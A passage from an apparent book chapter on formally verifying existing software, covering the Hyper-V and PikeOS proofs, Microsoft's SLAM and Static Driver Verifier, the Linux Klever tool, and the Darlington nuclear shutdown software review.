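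If all fourteen engineers had worked full time since November, this would amount to eight or nine person-years for a fifth of the code. Per line of code, that is two or three times as fast as the proof work specific to seL4, depending on which figure one uses for Hyper-V's size. However, the Hyper-V engineers had verified individual functions against their contracts, whereas the seL4 team had proved a theorem about the whole kernel's behaviour. The Hyper-V figure also leaves out the work of building VCC.

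Cohen, Paul and Schmaltz report in *Theory of Multi Core Hypervisor Verification* that the team had verified "crucial and tricky portions" of the product when the project ended in 2010, but they give no final percentage. They add that nobody at that point had an overall theory, even on paper, of what made such a hypervisor correct.

Part of the gap came from a possible circularity. A proof about C code normally assumes that the program has a working stack and that memory keeps what the program stores there. In a hypervisor, C code sets up the stacks and the memory translation, so the proof may assume what it should establish. Write buffers caused another problem. Each processor can briefly hold its own writes in a buffer that the others cannot see, but VCC's proofs treated every write as immediately visible to all processors. The team had worked out conditions that make this safe, but in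 2009 VCC did not check them.

Over the next two years, researchers worked out much of the missing theory, but Cohen, Paul and Schmaltz still listed open problems, including a proof that VCC is sound, a full treatment of interrupts, and the layer of the hypervisor that switches between threads. The correctness theorem for the whole hypervisor also remained unproved. They thought seL4's proof had gaps too, because it ignored devices and memory-management hardware and treated interrupts rather unrealistically. This is a rival group's view, but seL4's developers also listed the hardware among their assumptions.

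PikeOS was a much smaller target, with under 10,000 lines of code according to SYSGO. About a tenth of the code was assembly on the PowerPC processor the project used. According to *Lessons Learned From Microkernel Verification* (Baumann, Beckert and colleagues, 2012), the team considered only the single-processor configuration. They began with functions that had few links to the rest of the kernel and involved neither hardware nor concurrency, then verified a simple system call from top to bottom, including its assembly, which they translated into C code that simulates the processor. Later they added interruptions, memory management, and parts of the scheduler.

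The verified portion came to several thousand lines, including annotations. The memory manager had five lines of specification for each line of code. If that ratio held throughout, the team verified only about 500 to 1,500 lines of code. Bormer attributes the unfinished proof to limited resources and claims that the same method should extend to the rest of the kernel. That is possible, but the team had deliberately started with the easier functions and found that effort grows faster than the number of functions.

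### Writing the specification afterwards

Complicated algorithms and data structures, which Baumann and colleagues had expected to be a major difficulty, caused little trouble because SYSGO's programmers had avoided them in favour of code that is easy to maintain and certify. By then VCC could usually prove a single function with reasonable effort, once it had the right annotations. The team concluded that specification had become the bottleneck.

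Beckert and colleagues later drew on PikeOS and the Java voting system sElect to explain why legacy code is harder to verify. They found that its exact intended behavior is hard to work out, its modules are often divided in ways that don't suit a proof, and its programmers may have used features or habits that are hard to reason about.

PikeOS had plenty of documentation and had passed evaluations under DO-178B, a standard for aircraft software. Even so, the documents were of limited use for writing contracts. The reference manual describes one system call as setting the current thread's priority, limiting the new value to a maximum for the task, and returning the previous priority. For a valid request, the obvious postcondition is:

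*result* = priority at the time of the call, and new priority = min(*requested*, *maximum*).

Suppose a thread with priority 10 makes this call and asks for priority 20. The kernel can be interrupted during the call, and another thread may change the first thread's priority to 15 before the kernel records the old value. When the call resumes, it returns 15 instead of 10, so the obvious postcondition is false.

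A correct contract has to refer to a moment during the call. It might state that at some instant between call and return, the thread's priority equaled the result and the kernel replaced it with the new value. To write this, the verifier has to know where the kernel allows interruptions, which the manual's description of the call omits. The verifier also has to ask people who know the system whether returning 15 is what the designers wanted or a bug, because the code doesn't show which.

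Practitioners still report this problem. For *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), Brugger, Denis and Müller interviewed 30 people who use such methods and analysed 29 of the interviews. Eleven of the 29 said that verification is feasible only when the requirements are well defined, or is of little use when they are unclear. Most worked in academia and many develop verification tools, so they had reason to be optimistic about the field.

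### Modules that suit the programmers

PikeOS consists of many small functions that operate on the same large data structures. This makes each function easy to read and maintain, but the contracts needed to verify the functions depend heavily on each other.

Suppose one function changes a thread's priority and calls a second function to move the thread to the right queue. To prove the first function, the verifier may need the second function's contract to guarantee that all other threads stay where they are. Adding that guarantee means proving the second function again, and the new proof may work only under an extra precondition, for example that no thread appears twice in a queue. Every other function that calls the second one must now establish this precondition, so their contracts may have to change too.

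Baumann and colleagues found call chains of three levels even in relatively simple examples. VCC gave useful feedback about the function it was checking but little help when the problem was a mismatch between several contracts. It also required a contract for every function, however small. KeY, the prover that the sElect team used for Java, can instead replace a call to a small function with the function's body, which avoids some of these contracts.

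A verifier who designs the system can choose modules that suit the proof. With legacy code, the existing structure limits how much anyone can improve the modules. Separating two components that together provide one service exposes an awkward interface that the verifier must specify. Combining nearly unrelated components also adds work, because the verifier must state and prove that they do not interfere with each other.

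The PikeOS group experimented with LLBMC, a bounded model checker, to find mismatches earlier. LLBMC translates the contracts into run-time checks, then unrolls loops and inserts the bodies of called functions up to a fixed depth. The user can test a contract this way before writing all the auxiliary annotations that VCC needs. If the contract fails, LLBMC produces a concrete run that shows why. If it passes, the user has only a bounded proof and still needs VCC for a full one.

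### Code that forces manual work

sElect provides the clearest example of how programming style affects a proof. Beckert and colleagues compare the original code that returns the election result with a simplified version:

| Original code | Extra work for the verifier | Simplified version |
|---|---|---|
| Returns an empty reference if the result is not ready | A separate case in the contract | Unchanged |
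| Copies the totals into a new array, one at a time | A loop invariant, and reasoning about newly allocated memory | Returns the existing array |
| Turns the totals into text and the text into bytes | Reasoning about strings and their encoding | Leaves this step out |

The conversion to text caused the most serious difficulty. A person can easily see that the text depends only on the totals and so reveals nothing else about the votes, but to prove this, the verifier needs exact rules for turning numbers into digits, joining pieces of text, and encoding characters as bytes. Beckert and colleagues found such proofs extremely difficult even with a prover that supports strings.

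The simplified version is easier to prove partly because it does less. The server still has to send its result in some format, so separate code must do the conversion, and that code needs its own proof, test or assumption. Returning the existing array could be dangerous elsewhere, because any code that receives it can change the totals, but here the function is private, so only code in the same class can call it.

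Library functions may also be hard to specify, as may Java's reflection features, which let a program inspect and call its own parts at run time. Programmers often write general-purpose code that the system uses in only one way, and a verifier who does not realise this may specify behaviour that never matters.

PikeOS is weak evidence for this third difficulty, because SYSGO's programmers had kept their code simple and consistent. This helped with individual functions, but the specifications were still missing and the functions still depended on each other.

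### Two contracts for one square root

A specification can be correct and still be inconvenient. Beckert and colleagues give two postconditions for a function that takes a whole number *x* ≥ 0 and returns *r*, its square root rounded down:

(a) *r*² ≤ *x* < (*r* + 1)²

(b) For every *y* from 0 to *r*, *y*² ≤ *x*; and for every *z* > *r*, *z*² > *x*.

These describe the same result. Setting *y* = *r* and *z* = *r* + 1 in (b) gives (a). To get from (a) to (b), we first rule out negative values of *r*, because (a) requires *r*² < (*r* + 1)². If *y* lies between 0 and *r*, then *y*² ≤ *r*² ≤ *x*. If *z* > *r*, then *z* ≥ *r* + 1, so *z*² ≥ (*r* + 1)² > *x*.

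The two contracts can behave very differently in a prover. Consider a program that tests whether *x* is prime by trying every divisor up to *r*. Its proof requires that *d*² > *x* for every *d* larger than *r*. Contract (b) provides this immediately when the prover substitutes *d* for *z*. With (a), the prover must also derive *d*² ≥ (*r* + 1)² from *d* ≥ *r* + 1, and automatic solvers often have difficulty with products of variables.

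However, (a) is usually easier to prove about the square-root function itself, because it is just two inequalities. Statements like (b), which cover every *y* and *z*, require the prover to find the right values to substitute. Baumann and colleagues report that VCC could not prove that there is a whole number equal to 1 without an extra annotation, and that it was sensitive to the order of loop invariants.

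This means that anyone verifying a legacy function has to know both what it does and how other code uses it. It also means that some of the difficulty came from VCC rather than PikeOS, and would have affected a new kernel too.

### How much annotation the proofs needed

The ratios of specification to code that Beckert and colleagues collected come from projects of very different kinds. Baumann and colleagues add figures for the two commercial kernels:

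| Verified code | Specification or proof per unit of code | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Small trial hypervisor in Verisoft XT | 3 to 1 | Tokens |
| Hyper-V | At most 3 to 1 | Lines |
| Algorithms verified with KeY | 4 to 1 | Lines |
| PikeOS memory manager | 5 to 1 | Lines |
| seL4 | Almost 11 to 1 | Lines of proof script |

The last figure does not match the published counts for seL4, which give a ratio of about 23 to 1 for the C code alone. Baumann and colleagues also count the Haskell prototype as code, which brings the total to about 15,000 lines and the ratio to about 13 to 1. Whichever count is used, the table is a poor basis for comparing the two methods, because a line of Isabelle proof script and a VCC annotation are different kinds of work.

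The comparison between the two hypervisors is more useful because both projects used VCC. The trial hypervisor was simple, with about 2,500 tokens of code, and the team completed its functional verification. Hyper-V was a large product not written with proof in mind, yet its reported maximum ratio of annotations to code was about the same. In June 2009, Hyper-V had less than one line of annotation for each line of verified code, assuming the total of 100,000 lines. Legacy code may therefore not need many more annotations than new code. The extra effort goes more into finding annotations that work, including failed attempts that a count of the final lines does not show.

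### Breaking the problem into concerns

Beckert and colleagues propose dividing a legacy system into "concerns". A concern is a pair (*S*, *P*), where *P* is part of the program and *S* is part of its specification. Two concerns can cover the same code, for example if one is about correct totals and the other about secrecy. The verifier then applies four operations, repeatedly and in whatever order suits the system.

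Decomposition splits a concern into smaller ones. In sElect, the code that counts votes also calls a logger, which changes the program's global state. A direct proof would have to show that these changes cannot affect the election result. The team instead used program slicing, an automatic analysis that finds which parts of a program can influence a chosen result. The slice left out the logger, so the team could verify the vote-counting code on the assumption that logging does not interfere. That assumption relies on the slicing technique being correct, so the technique is part of the trusted base.

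Abstraction hides detail that the main argument does not need. A verifier might treat a linked structure in memory as a mathematical set, and prove separately that the code implements the set correctly. Or, in a proof of the sorting algorithm Quicksort, the verifier could let the algorithm divide its data around any element. Quicksort sorts correctly whichever element it uses, so this part of the proof can ignore how the real code chooses one.

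Substitution replaces the code or its specification with a version that is easier to verify, such as the simplified result function in sElect. The verifier does not have to prove that the new version matches the old one, because the new version is now the product. The owner must therefore be willing to use it, and the verifier must recheck any finished proofs that relied on the old version. The PikeOS team could not substitute code, because customers had already deployed the system.

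Each remaining concern then needs local verification by a suitable method. Beckert and colleagues would use an interactive prover where necessary, but they also accept automatic checks, testing, or simply recording the concern as an assumption. This makes large systems more manageable, but the final result is only as strong as its weakest parts, and users need to know which parts those are.

They also advise against working purely top down or bottom up. If the verifier starts with the requirements for the whole system, the contracts tend to omit details such as the maximum size of a table, and many proofs have to be repeated when the omissions are discovered. Starting with the smallest functions avoids this problem but wastes effort on cases that never arise. For example, it is easier to forbid an out-of-range array access in a precondition than to specify what happens after one.

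Beckert and colleagues instead recommend starting in several places, guided by which functions call which, and revising the contracts in short rounds until they fit together. They applied parts of this approach to sElect, verifying a series of prototypes, each slightly more complex than the last. They found this easier than writing the complete specification in one step, though a single proof could still take more than 200,000 applications of logical rules. sElect is a modest-sized system, so this is encouraging but limited evidence that the approach would work on kernels.

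### Proving that two versions agree

Commercial code also changes while people are verifying it. At first the PikeOS team applied SYSGO's updates to its own copy, which left less time for proofs. Later it worked on a fixed version instead. Its proofs then applied to an old snapshot, and to cover the current product the team would have had to adapt the annotations in one large effort at the end. Brugger and colleagues found that keeping proofs up to date was still a major barrier in 2025 and had no mature solution.

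Regression verification can reduce this work in some cases. The verifier proves that two versions of a program behave the same way, instead of proving the new version against its full specification. The argument is simple:

If *P*(*i*) = *P′*(*i*) for every input *i*, and *P* satisfies its specification on every input, then *P′* does too.

When two versions have a similar structure, the difficulty of proving them equivalent depends mainly on the differences between them, so a small change to a large function may need only a small proof. In general, though, proving equivalence is as hard as proving functional correctness, so the method offers little help when a programmer has completely reorganised the code. If the new version fixes a bug or adds a feature, the two are no longer strictly equivalent, and the verifier has to state exactly how they should differ.

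Beckert and colleagues suggest another use, particularly relevant to code that nobody may change. The verifier writes a clean prototype, proves it correct, and then proves that the legacy code behaves the same way. For sElect's result function, the hardest step would remain. The prototype returns an array of numbers and the original returns bytes, so the verifier would still have to prove that the bytes encode the numbers correctly.

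### Whether a rewrite would have cost less

The two Verisoft projects give some support to Beckert and colleagues' view that rewriting is rarely the best choice. The first project illustrates the risk to performance. A replacement for PikeOS would also have to repeat the evaluations that the existing kernel had already passed for use in aircraft.

They make an exception when the owner wants full functional correctness for the whole system, which was the original aim for PikeOS. The kernel was about the same size as seL4, whose developers expected a second such kernel to take 8 person-years. If that estimate is right, a rewrite might have achieved this aim sooner than verifying the existing code. The comparison is uncertain because Verisoft XT had only three years, during which VCC kept changing, and because the seL4 team had ruled out many of the interruptions that PikeOS allows.

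The case for rewriting Hyper-V was weaker. The hypervisor was about ten times the size of seL4 and ran on several processors, and its speed depended on the complicated algorithms that made it hard to verify. A simpler version might have been easier to verify, but Microsoft would have had to accept a slower product or add many of the optimisations back.

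## Windows and Linux device drivers: checking narrow rules automatically

Verisoft XT tried to prove that PikeOS and Hyper-V did everything they were supposed to do, and spent much of its effort working out what that was. Several years earlier, another group at Microsoft had begun checking much more code by checking much less about it. The group worked on device drivers, the programs that connect hardware such as printers and network cards to the operating system. It checked only whether drivers followed certain rules when interacting with the Windows kernel, not whether they operated the hardware correctly.

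Thomas Ball and Sriram Rajamani started the SLAM project at Microsoft Research in early 2000. Ball, Cook and colleagues (2004) explain in *SLAM and Static Driver Verifier* why they chose drivers. Most Windows drivers run inside the kernel, and users blame Windows when a bad one crashes the machine. Microsoft shipped only about 500 drivers on a Windows CD, while other companies had written far more. Ball, Bounimova and colleagues (2006) cite an estimate in *Thorough Static Analysis of Device Drivers* that driver bugs caused 85% of Windows XP crashes.

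Drivers also suited the method. They usually had fewer than 100,000 lines of C, and most rules concerned the order of calls and depended little on data. The drivers all used the same interface, the Windows Driver Model (WDM), which had over 800 functions. The tool could check a rule for this interface against every WDM driver, whereas a contract written for PikeOS applied to only one function in one kernel.

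### Interface rules and the people who wrote them

An interface rule is a small state machine that follows a driver's calls to the kernel. The rule for a spinlock, a simple lock that keeps two processors from using the same data at once, has two states:

- The lock starts as unlocked.
- Acquiring it changes the state to locked. If it was already locked, the driver has broken the rule.
- Releasing it changes the state to unlocked. If it was already unlocked, the driver has broken the rule.

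The full version tracks each lock separately. Other rules forbid a driver from completing the same input/output request twice, or from deleting its device object while handling a notification that someone has unplugged the device. A finite run can show a violation of any of these rules. The tool could not check that a driver eventually answers every request, because no finite run can refute that.

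Like the PikeOS team, the researchers found that nobody had written the rules down precisely. They started from the documentation and a Windows developer's list of common driver problems. One colleague used scattered documents and the kernel's source code to draw a diagram of the legal states of an input/output request, and rules based on it helped find five previously unknown bugs. When SLAM reported a violation, the researchers emailed two driver experts in the Windows division, who either confirmed the bug or explained why the code was fine. Kernel experts often disagreed about what the rules were for plug-and-play and power management.

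According to the project's 2011 retrospective, *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM*, one senior manager said, "It takes a Ph.D. to develop API rules." In 2007 the team wrote guidelines for developing rules and passed the work to two software engineers with no background in verification, who later taught others. The version released with Windows 7 in 2009 had more than 210 rules. Verification experts wrote 60 of them, and engineers and interns wrote or revised the rest.

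### The algorithm on ten lines of code

The following fragment is a variation on the retrospective's own example.

```
 1  void send(int x, char data) {
 2      initialise(&lock);
 3      if (x > 0)
 4          acquire(&lock);
 5      count = count + 1;
 6      buffer[0] = data;
 7      if (x > 0)
 8          release(&lock);
 9      return;
10  }
```

The code obeys the spinlock rule, because both tests of *x* give the same answer. SLAM has to discover that *x* matters.

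**Abstract.** SLAM builds a simplified program with the same branches, loops and calls as the driver. Its variables can only be true or false, and each represents a fact about the driver. SLAM begins with the facts mentioned in the rule, which here is only *L*, meaning that the driver holds the lock. Lines 5 and 6 cannot affect *L*, so SLAM drops them. The simplified program contains no information about *x*, so it may go either way at lines 3 and 7.

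**Search.** A model checker explores every path through the simplified program:

| At line 3 | At line 7 | Value of *L* | Spinlock rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquire | Release | False, true, false | Obeyed |
| Acquire | Skip | False, true | Obeyed |
| Skip | Release | Already false at the release | Broken |
| Skip | Skip | False | Obeyed |

The second path ends with the lock still held. This simple rule allows that, so catching it would require another check at the end.

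**Test the violation.** SLAM now follows the third path through the original C code and collects the conditions for taking it. Skipping line 4 requires *x* ≤ 0, and reaching line 8 requires *x* > 0. Nothing in between changes *x*, so the path requires a number that satisfies

*x* ≤ 0 and *x* > 0.

A theorem prover establishes that no such number exists. The violation is a false alarm.

**Add facts and repeat.** The contradiction concerns whether *x* > 0, so SLAM adds a second variable, *P*, to track this. It also uses pointer analysis to show that the write on line 6 doesn't change *x*. In the new simplified program, lines 3 and 7 both test *P*, so the driver acquires and then releases the lock if *P* is true and does neither if *P* is false. The model checker finds no violation, and SLAM reports that the code obeys the rule.

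This conclusion is valid because the C code refines the simplified program, so if no simplified run breaks the rule, no real run does either. A simplified run can break the rule even when no real run does, so SLAM has to test each violation. If line 7 had said *x* ≥ 0, the conditions would have been *x* ≤ 0 and *x* ≥ 0, which *x* = 0 satisfies. SLAM would then have reported a real bug and the path that leads to it.

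The same procedure can handle some loops. In an example from 2006, a driver acquires a lock at the start of each pass. If it finds a request waiting, it releases the lock and adds one to a packet counter. Otherwise it keeps the lock. The loop repeats if the counter has changed. SLAM's first attempt produces a false alarm in which the driver acquires the lock twice. SLAM then tracks whether the counter has changed since the pass began, which lets it prove that at the end of every pass the driver holds the lock exactly when the counter has not changed. VCC users had to write loop invariants like this by hand.

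SLAM may keep adding facts forever without reaching an answer, so it runs under a time limit. Each new fact can also double the number of states to search. In practice the rules needed few facts, averaging about eight at each program point for one set of sample drivers.

### Building a stand-in for Windows

A driver depends on Windows to call its routines, and those routines call functions in the kernel. The Windows kernel was much too large for SLAM to analyse along with each driver, so the team wrote a model of this environment by hand in C. One part of the model, the harness, calls the driver's routines as Windows would. The other consists of stubs, short replacements for the kernel functions that a driver may call.

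The stub for IoAllocateAdapterChannel, which a driver calls to reserve hardware for a data transfer, does nothing except return success or an out-of-resources error. SLAM explores both possibilities at every call. This exposes mistakes in the driver's error handling, which testers find hard to trigger because real kernel calls rarely fail.

The simpler of the two harnesses calls any one of the driver's routines from an arbitrary starting state. A pass with this harness is a strong result, but the harness causes false alarms when a routine relies on something that an earlier one set up. The longer harness loads the driver, adds and starts the device, calls one routine, removes the device and unloads the driver. This avoids many false alarms but takes longer to analyse. Trying every possible sequence of routines would have taken too long.

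An inaccurate model of the kernel can cause false alarms or missed bugs. Suppose that two kernel functions always succeed or fail together, but their stubs succeed or fail independently. SLAM will then explore combinations that never occur in Windows and may report a false alarm. If a stub never fails although the real function can, SLAM will not enter the driver's error handling at that point and will miss any bug there. Developers notice the first kind of mistake because they have to investigate the report, but they have no reason to investigate the second because the driver passes the check.

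Ball and colleagues (2006) traced almost all their false alarms to the rules and the environment model rather than to SLAM itself. Static Driver Verifier (SDV), the product developed from the research prototype, combined SLAM with the rules, the model and scripts that let a developer run it without writing annotations. Much of the effort of turning the prototype into a product went into the model. In early 2003 the team had to rewrite the kernel model and harnesses because SLAM kept failing to eliminate false alarms. The team also experimented with deriving models from the real Windows code. By early 2004 the Windows division had six people working full-time on SDV.

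### What the checks found

The first large trial of SDV covered 126 WDM drivers, averaging 12,000 lines each. The drivers had been in use for years, and Windows experts had reviewed them. SDV reported 206 defects. By 2006 the team had investigated 65 of these with the drivers' developers and found that 53 were real bugs and 12 were false alarms.

One of the real bugs was in the Windows parallel-port driver, whose source Microsoft also published as a sample. If someone pulled a laptop out of its docking station just as the system was closing the port, the driver completed the close request, jumped to its normal exit and completed the request again. Completing a request frees its memory, so by then the memory might have belonged to something else. Code reviews and extensive testing had missed the bug, which depended on timing that testers could hardly arrange.

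The 2006 paper also gives a breakdown for 26 sample drivers and 64 rules, with each check applying one rule to one driver:

| Result | Checks |
|---|---|
| Pass, because no chain of calls could lead to a violation | 885 |
| Pass, after the full analysis | 661 |
| Violation reported | 32 |
| Time limit of about 33 minutes reached | 64 |
| Other failure to reach a result | 26 |

*The published total is 1,664 checks, although these figures add up to 1,668.*

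About 93% of checks therefore ended in a pass, but more than half of those passes required almost no analysis.

By 2010 the team had rebuilt the engine. Ball, Bounimova and colleagues (2010), in *SLAM2*, compared results for WDM and for the kernel-mode part of a newer interface, the Windows Driver Framework (WDF):

| Interface and SDV version | Checks without a result | Reported defects that were false |
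|---|---|---|
| WDM, version 1.6 | 6% of 4,692 | 19.7% of 157 |
| WDM, version 2.0 | 3.3% of 5,727 | 0.4% of 512 |
| WDF, version 1.6 | 1% of 3,111 | 25% of 300 |
| WDF, version 2.0 | 0.04% of 5,202 | 0% of 271 |

The paper's main claim is that false alarms on WDM drivers fell from 25.7% to under 4%. These figures appear to be sums of the two columns, although the columns are percentages of different totals. Some of the test drivers also had deliberately planted bugs, which may have made the share of false reports look unusually low. The retrospective gives worse figures for the same version, with 10% of reports false on WDM drivers and 2% on WDF drivers.

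During the development of Windows 7, SDV found 270 real bugs in 140 drivers that all the other tools had already checked. Microsoft fixed every bug SDV found in its own drivers and required them to pass SDV before shipping. Microsoft had no reliable figures for drivers from other companies.

The two interfaces also allow a comparison between verifying afterwards and designing for verification. The team wrote the WDM rules long after WDM came into use, but wrote the WDF rules while Microsoft was still designing WDF. If a rule was awkward to express, the designers tried to change the interface. This probably helped WDF drivers do much better in version 2.0, but they were also much smaller, because WDF does more of the work for them. In version 1.6 they had a higher share of false reports than WDM drivers, and most of the later improvement came from better rules and a better environment model.

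### Following the Linux kernel

Researchers at the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming in Moscow developed similar tools for Linux, first called Linux Driver Verification and later Klever. *Klever* (Zakharov, Novikov and Shchepetkov, 2023) puts the size of Linux 5.7.7 at 27 million lines. In the year before its release, developers added 2.6 million lines and deleted 1.2 million.

No model checker can handle that much code at once. Klever therefore checks modules, the separately loadable parts of Linux that include most drivers and file systems. One configuration of Linux 5.12 had more than 8,000 modules, with an average length of 1,700 lines and a median of 500. This makes each check manageable, but someone has to model the rest of the kernel as the module's environment.

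Klever generates part of each model automatically. It finds the functions that load and unload a module, then looks for callbacks. These are functions that the module registers for the kernel to call later, for example when a USB device appears. Klever matches them with handwritten descriptions of how the kernel uses each kind of callback. It inserts the resulting model into a copy of the code, so nobody has to edit the kernel's source.

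The descriptions still have to keep up with changes in Linux. For example, the function IS_ERR tests whether a pointer is really an error code. It returned an integer until Linux 3.15, when developers changed the result to a Boolean. Its meaning stayed the same, so Klever could keep its model and needed only a second way of attaching it. If a function's meaning changes, someone may have to write a new model.

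By 2023 the environment descriptions for Linux came to about 20,000 lines in Klever's own language and 1,500 lines of C, roughly four times as much as the rules. They suited six kernel versions, from 2.6.33 to 5.5, the newest of which was already more than three years old, and the results could be worse on others. Extending the coverage was also getting harder. The 100 most common kinds of callback accounted for over 80% of all callbacks in Linux 3.14, and Zakharov and colleagues expected significantly better coverage to take much more work than they had already done. By comparison, a typical new rule took an expert about a week and a novice about a month.

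If the model never calls one of a module's callbacks, the module may pass only because Klever has not analysed the faulty code, so Klever shows which lines the analysis covered. Microsoft's developers worked for the company that controlled the interface, so they could ask its designers what a function was supposed to do or even get a new interface changed. Klever's developers had to follow changes made by the Linux community.

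### Whether a pass counts as a proof

An SDV pass covers every path for the rule in question, given the model, so it is closer to a proof than a clean test run is. Ball and colleagues (2006) call it a guarantee with caveats. The rules cover only a small part of what a driver should do, however, and the developers of these tools usually measured success by the number of bugs found.

SDV makes three assumptions that substantially limit its results. It assumes that only one thread runs at a time, so it misses errors that arise when threads interfere with one another. It treats integers as unlimited in size, so it can miss errors caused by overflow. It also assumes that the driver never writes through a stray pointer. This last assumption is the most troubling because users were checking drivers they didn't trust. The proof of the seL4 kernel, by contrast, rules out such errors. Another tool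 could in principle check drivers for stray writes, and Amazon's later bounded proofs of C libraries address memory errors directly.

Users also had to trust the engine. When the Microsoft team replaced SLAM's first engine with SLAM2, 64 checks that had passed now ran out of time or memory. Ball and colleagues (2010) had strong evidence that the old engine had wrongly excluded some possible runs, though they did not investigate each case. SLAM2 also found real bugs in eight checks that Yogi, another Microsoft engine, had passed. Klever's developers knowingly accept a similar weakness. Existing model checkers could not handle its full models of parallel events, so Klever usually puts the events in sequence and omits some of the ways they could overlap.

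A pass is therefore best understood as a proof that depends on conditions, some of which nobody has checked for the driver in question. A reader can check them by eye for the ten-line fragment above, but not for a parallel-port driver of nearly 25,000 lines. Still, a pass gives the driver's owner much more assurance than a clean test run, and getting one takes almost no labour once the rules and the environment model exist. Verifying what drivers do, beyond these rules, is a larger task, which the chapter on xv6 covers as part of a whole kernel.

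### Why Microsoft retired SDV

Microsoft no longer supports SDV. In its *SDV Deprecation Announcement*, it told driver developers that it would leave the tool out of its development kit for Windows 11 24H2. In *Static Driver Verifier Concepts*, it directs anyone who still wants SDV to a kit from October 2023.

The replacement is CodeQL, a tool from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub that turns source code into a database that developers can search for suspicious patterns. According to *CodeQL overview*, companies that submit a driver to Microsoft's hardware compatibility programme must run CodeQL on its source and fix every violation marked "Must-Fix". The requirement applies to current versions of Windows, and in the forum thread *Lost in CodeQL Land when setting up my VM lab for HLK testing*, a developer describes trying to meet it for Windows 11 26H1, the early 2026 release.

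Microsoft said it chose CodeQL because GitHub already has a team maintaining the engine, outside developers can contribute queries, and the tool works on more kinds of driver project. Several developers who replied to the announcement were not sorry to lose SDV, which they said had been difficult to run for years. One said that SDV and an older Microsoft tool had started to miss serious errors that they used to catch. These reports are anecdotal, but they fit the experience with Klever. Drivers, compilers and kernel interfaces kept changing, and SDV remained useful only as long as people kept updating it.

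CodeQL cannot use SDV's rules, so Microsoft has to rewrite any it wants to keep, and it acknowledged that CodeQL did not yet match what SDV could check. The results also mean something different, because a search that finds nothing shows that a driver obeys a rule only if the query would catch every possible violation. Microsoft does not claim this for its queries. Developers who depend on a missing SDV rule can ask Microsoft to port it or write the query themselves.

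## Darlington and the Paris railway: control software proved late, then built for proof

Comparing seL4 with PikeOS means comparing different kernels, teams and tools. Two operators of safety-critical equipment offer a closer comparison. Ontario Hydro, then the province's public power company, had to verify the finished shutdown software of its Darlington nuclear station before it could run the reactors at full power. It later redesigned the software to make verification easier. For RATP, which runs the Paris metro, engineers added proofs to one train-control system late in the project. RATP then required a supplier to use proof in building the next one.

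### A finished system without a licence

Each of Darlington's four reactors has two independent shutdown systems. One drops neutron-absorbing rods into the core, and the other injects a neutron-absorbing liquid. Each system has three sets of computers that read the plant's sensors many times a second, and two of the three must agree before the reactor shuts down, or "trips". Darlington was the first Canadian station to leave this decision entirely to software.

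For *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods*, Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston (1993) interviewed people on both sides of the dispute that followed. The regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, accepted the idea of computerised shutdown in 1982. By 1987 it doubted that anyone could review the code properly or maintain it safely, and hired the computer scientist David Parnas as an adviser. Parnas recommended restructuring the software around information hiding, in which each module conceals one decision that may later change.

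Ontario Hydro and AECL, the state-owned company that had developed the software, refused. They had modelled it on a proven hardware system and tested it extensively, and they thought a rewrite would introduce new dangers. In January 1989 Parnas proposed letting the companies keep the code if they showed mathematically that it matched its requirements and did nothing else.

The existing requirements were in English and pseudocode, so the companies first had to make them precise. *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry* (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, 2011) describes how the companies divided the work. One team wrote the required behaviour as function tables. A second team worked out a function table for every subprogram in the code. A third team, independent of the second, compared the two sets of tables and analysed every difference.

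### A function table for one trip condition

A function table lists conditions and gives a result for each. Wassyng and Lawford (2003), in *Lessons Learned from a Successful Implementation of Formal Methods*, state two rules for such tables: no two conditions may hold at once, and together the conditions must cover every case. They reproduce a table from the 1989 verification that concerns a trip on low readings from five sensors. For one sensor with fixed limits, it amounts to this:

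| Reading *x* | State of the sensor's trip signal |
|---|---|
| *x* < 2745 | Tripped |
| 2745 ≤ *x* ≤ 2795 | As before |
| *x* > 2795 | Not tripped |

The middle row stops the signal from switching on and off when a reading hovers around the limit. Every reading matches exactly one row, so the table meets both rules.

Now suppose a programmer had implemented this requirement with three lines of FORTRAN, invented here for illustration:

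```
M = X - 2745
IF (M .LT. 0) TRIP = 1
IF (M .GE. 50) TRIP = 0
```

The analyst has to describe the code's effect without the intermediate variable M, because the requirements do not mention it. M is below 0 exactly when X is below 2745, and M is at least 50 exactly when X is at least 2795. If neither condition holds, TRIP keeps its old value. The comparison then needs four cases:

| Reading *x* | Required state | State in the code |
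|---|---|---|
| *x* < 2745 | Tripped | Tripped |
| 2745 ≤ *x* < 2795 | As before | As before |
| *x* = 2795 | As before | **Not tripped** |
| *x* > 2795 | Not tripped | Not tripped |

If the readings are 2740, 2770 and 2795, the signal should stay tripped throughout, but the code cancels it at 2795. A tester who tried 2740, 2770 and 2800 would not notice the mistake. The comparison reveals it, but not whether cancelling a trip one unit early is dangerous. At Darlington, Ontario Hydro's safety division had to resolve such discrepancies, and programmers changed the code only where there was a safety concern.

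Real subprograms needed far longer tables. In *Parnas Tables*, Kelly, who worked on the verification team, shows a routine for averaging power readings. It had 34 executable lines, and he estimates that its tables would fill about 21 pages.

### What the late verification cost

The teams did almost everything by hand, using spreadsheets to lay out the tables, while the method kept changing. Formal inspection of the rod system began in August 1989 and of the liquid system in January 1990. The regulator issued a licence for full power in February 1990. Alan Wassyng, whom the project had hired for six weeks, stayed for nearly ten months. Kelly says he and many colleagues worked 60 to 70 hours a week for a year.

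| Item | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 35 person-years | Craigen and colleagues |
| Largest number of staff at one time | 25 to 30 | Craigen and colleagues |
| Cost of verification | 25% of C$16 million, or about C$4 million | Craigen and colleagues |
| Cost of verification | "$18M+" in one place, "upwards of" $30 million in another | Kelly |
| Delay to the licence | At least two to three months, perhaps up to a year | Craigen and colleagues |
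| Interest during the delay | C$20 million a month | Craigen and colleagues |
| Interest during the delay | About $1.8 million a day | Kelly |

Kelly calculates his lower cost figure as 60 × 60 × 52 × 100, presumably 60 people working 60 hours a week for 52 weeks at $100 an hour. That is about 187,000 hours, whereas 35 person-years at 1,800 hours each is only 63,000. Craigen and colleagues collected their figures from the companies soon after the event, so theirs are probably more reliable, though they may leave out unpaid overtime.

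On either account, the delay could easily have cost more than the verification. Even the shortest estimate of the delay implies C$40 million in interest, while the companies had expected computers to save them C$1 million compared with a hardware system. But Parnas noted that vibration and faulty bearings had also delayed the station.

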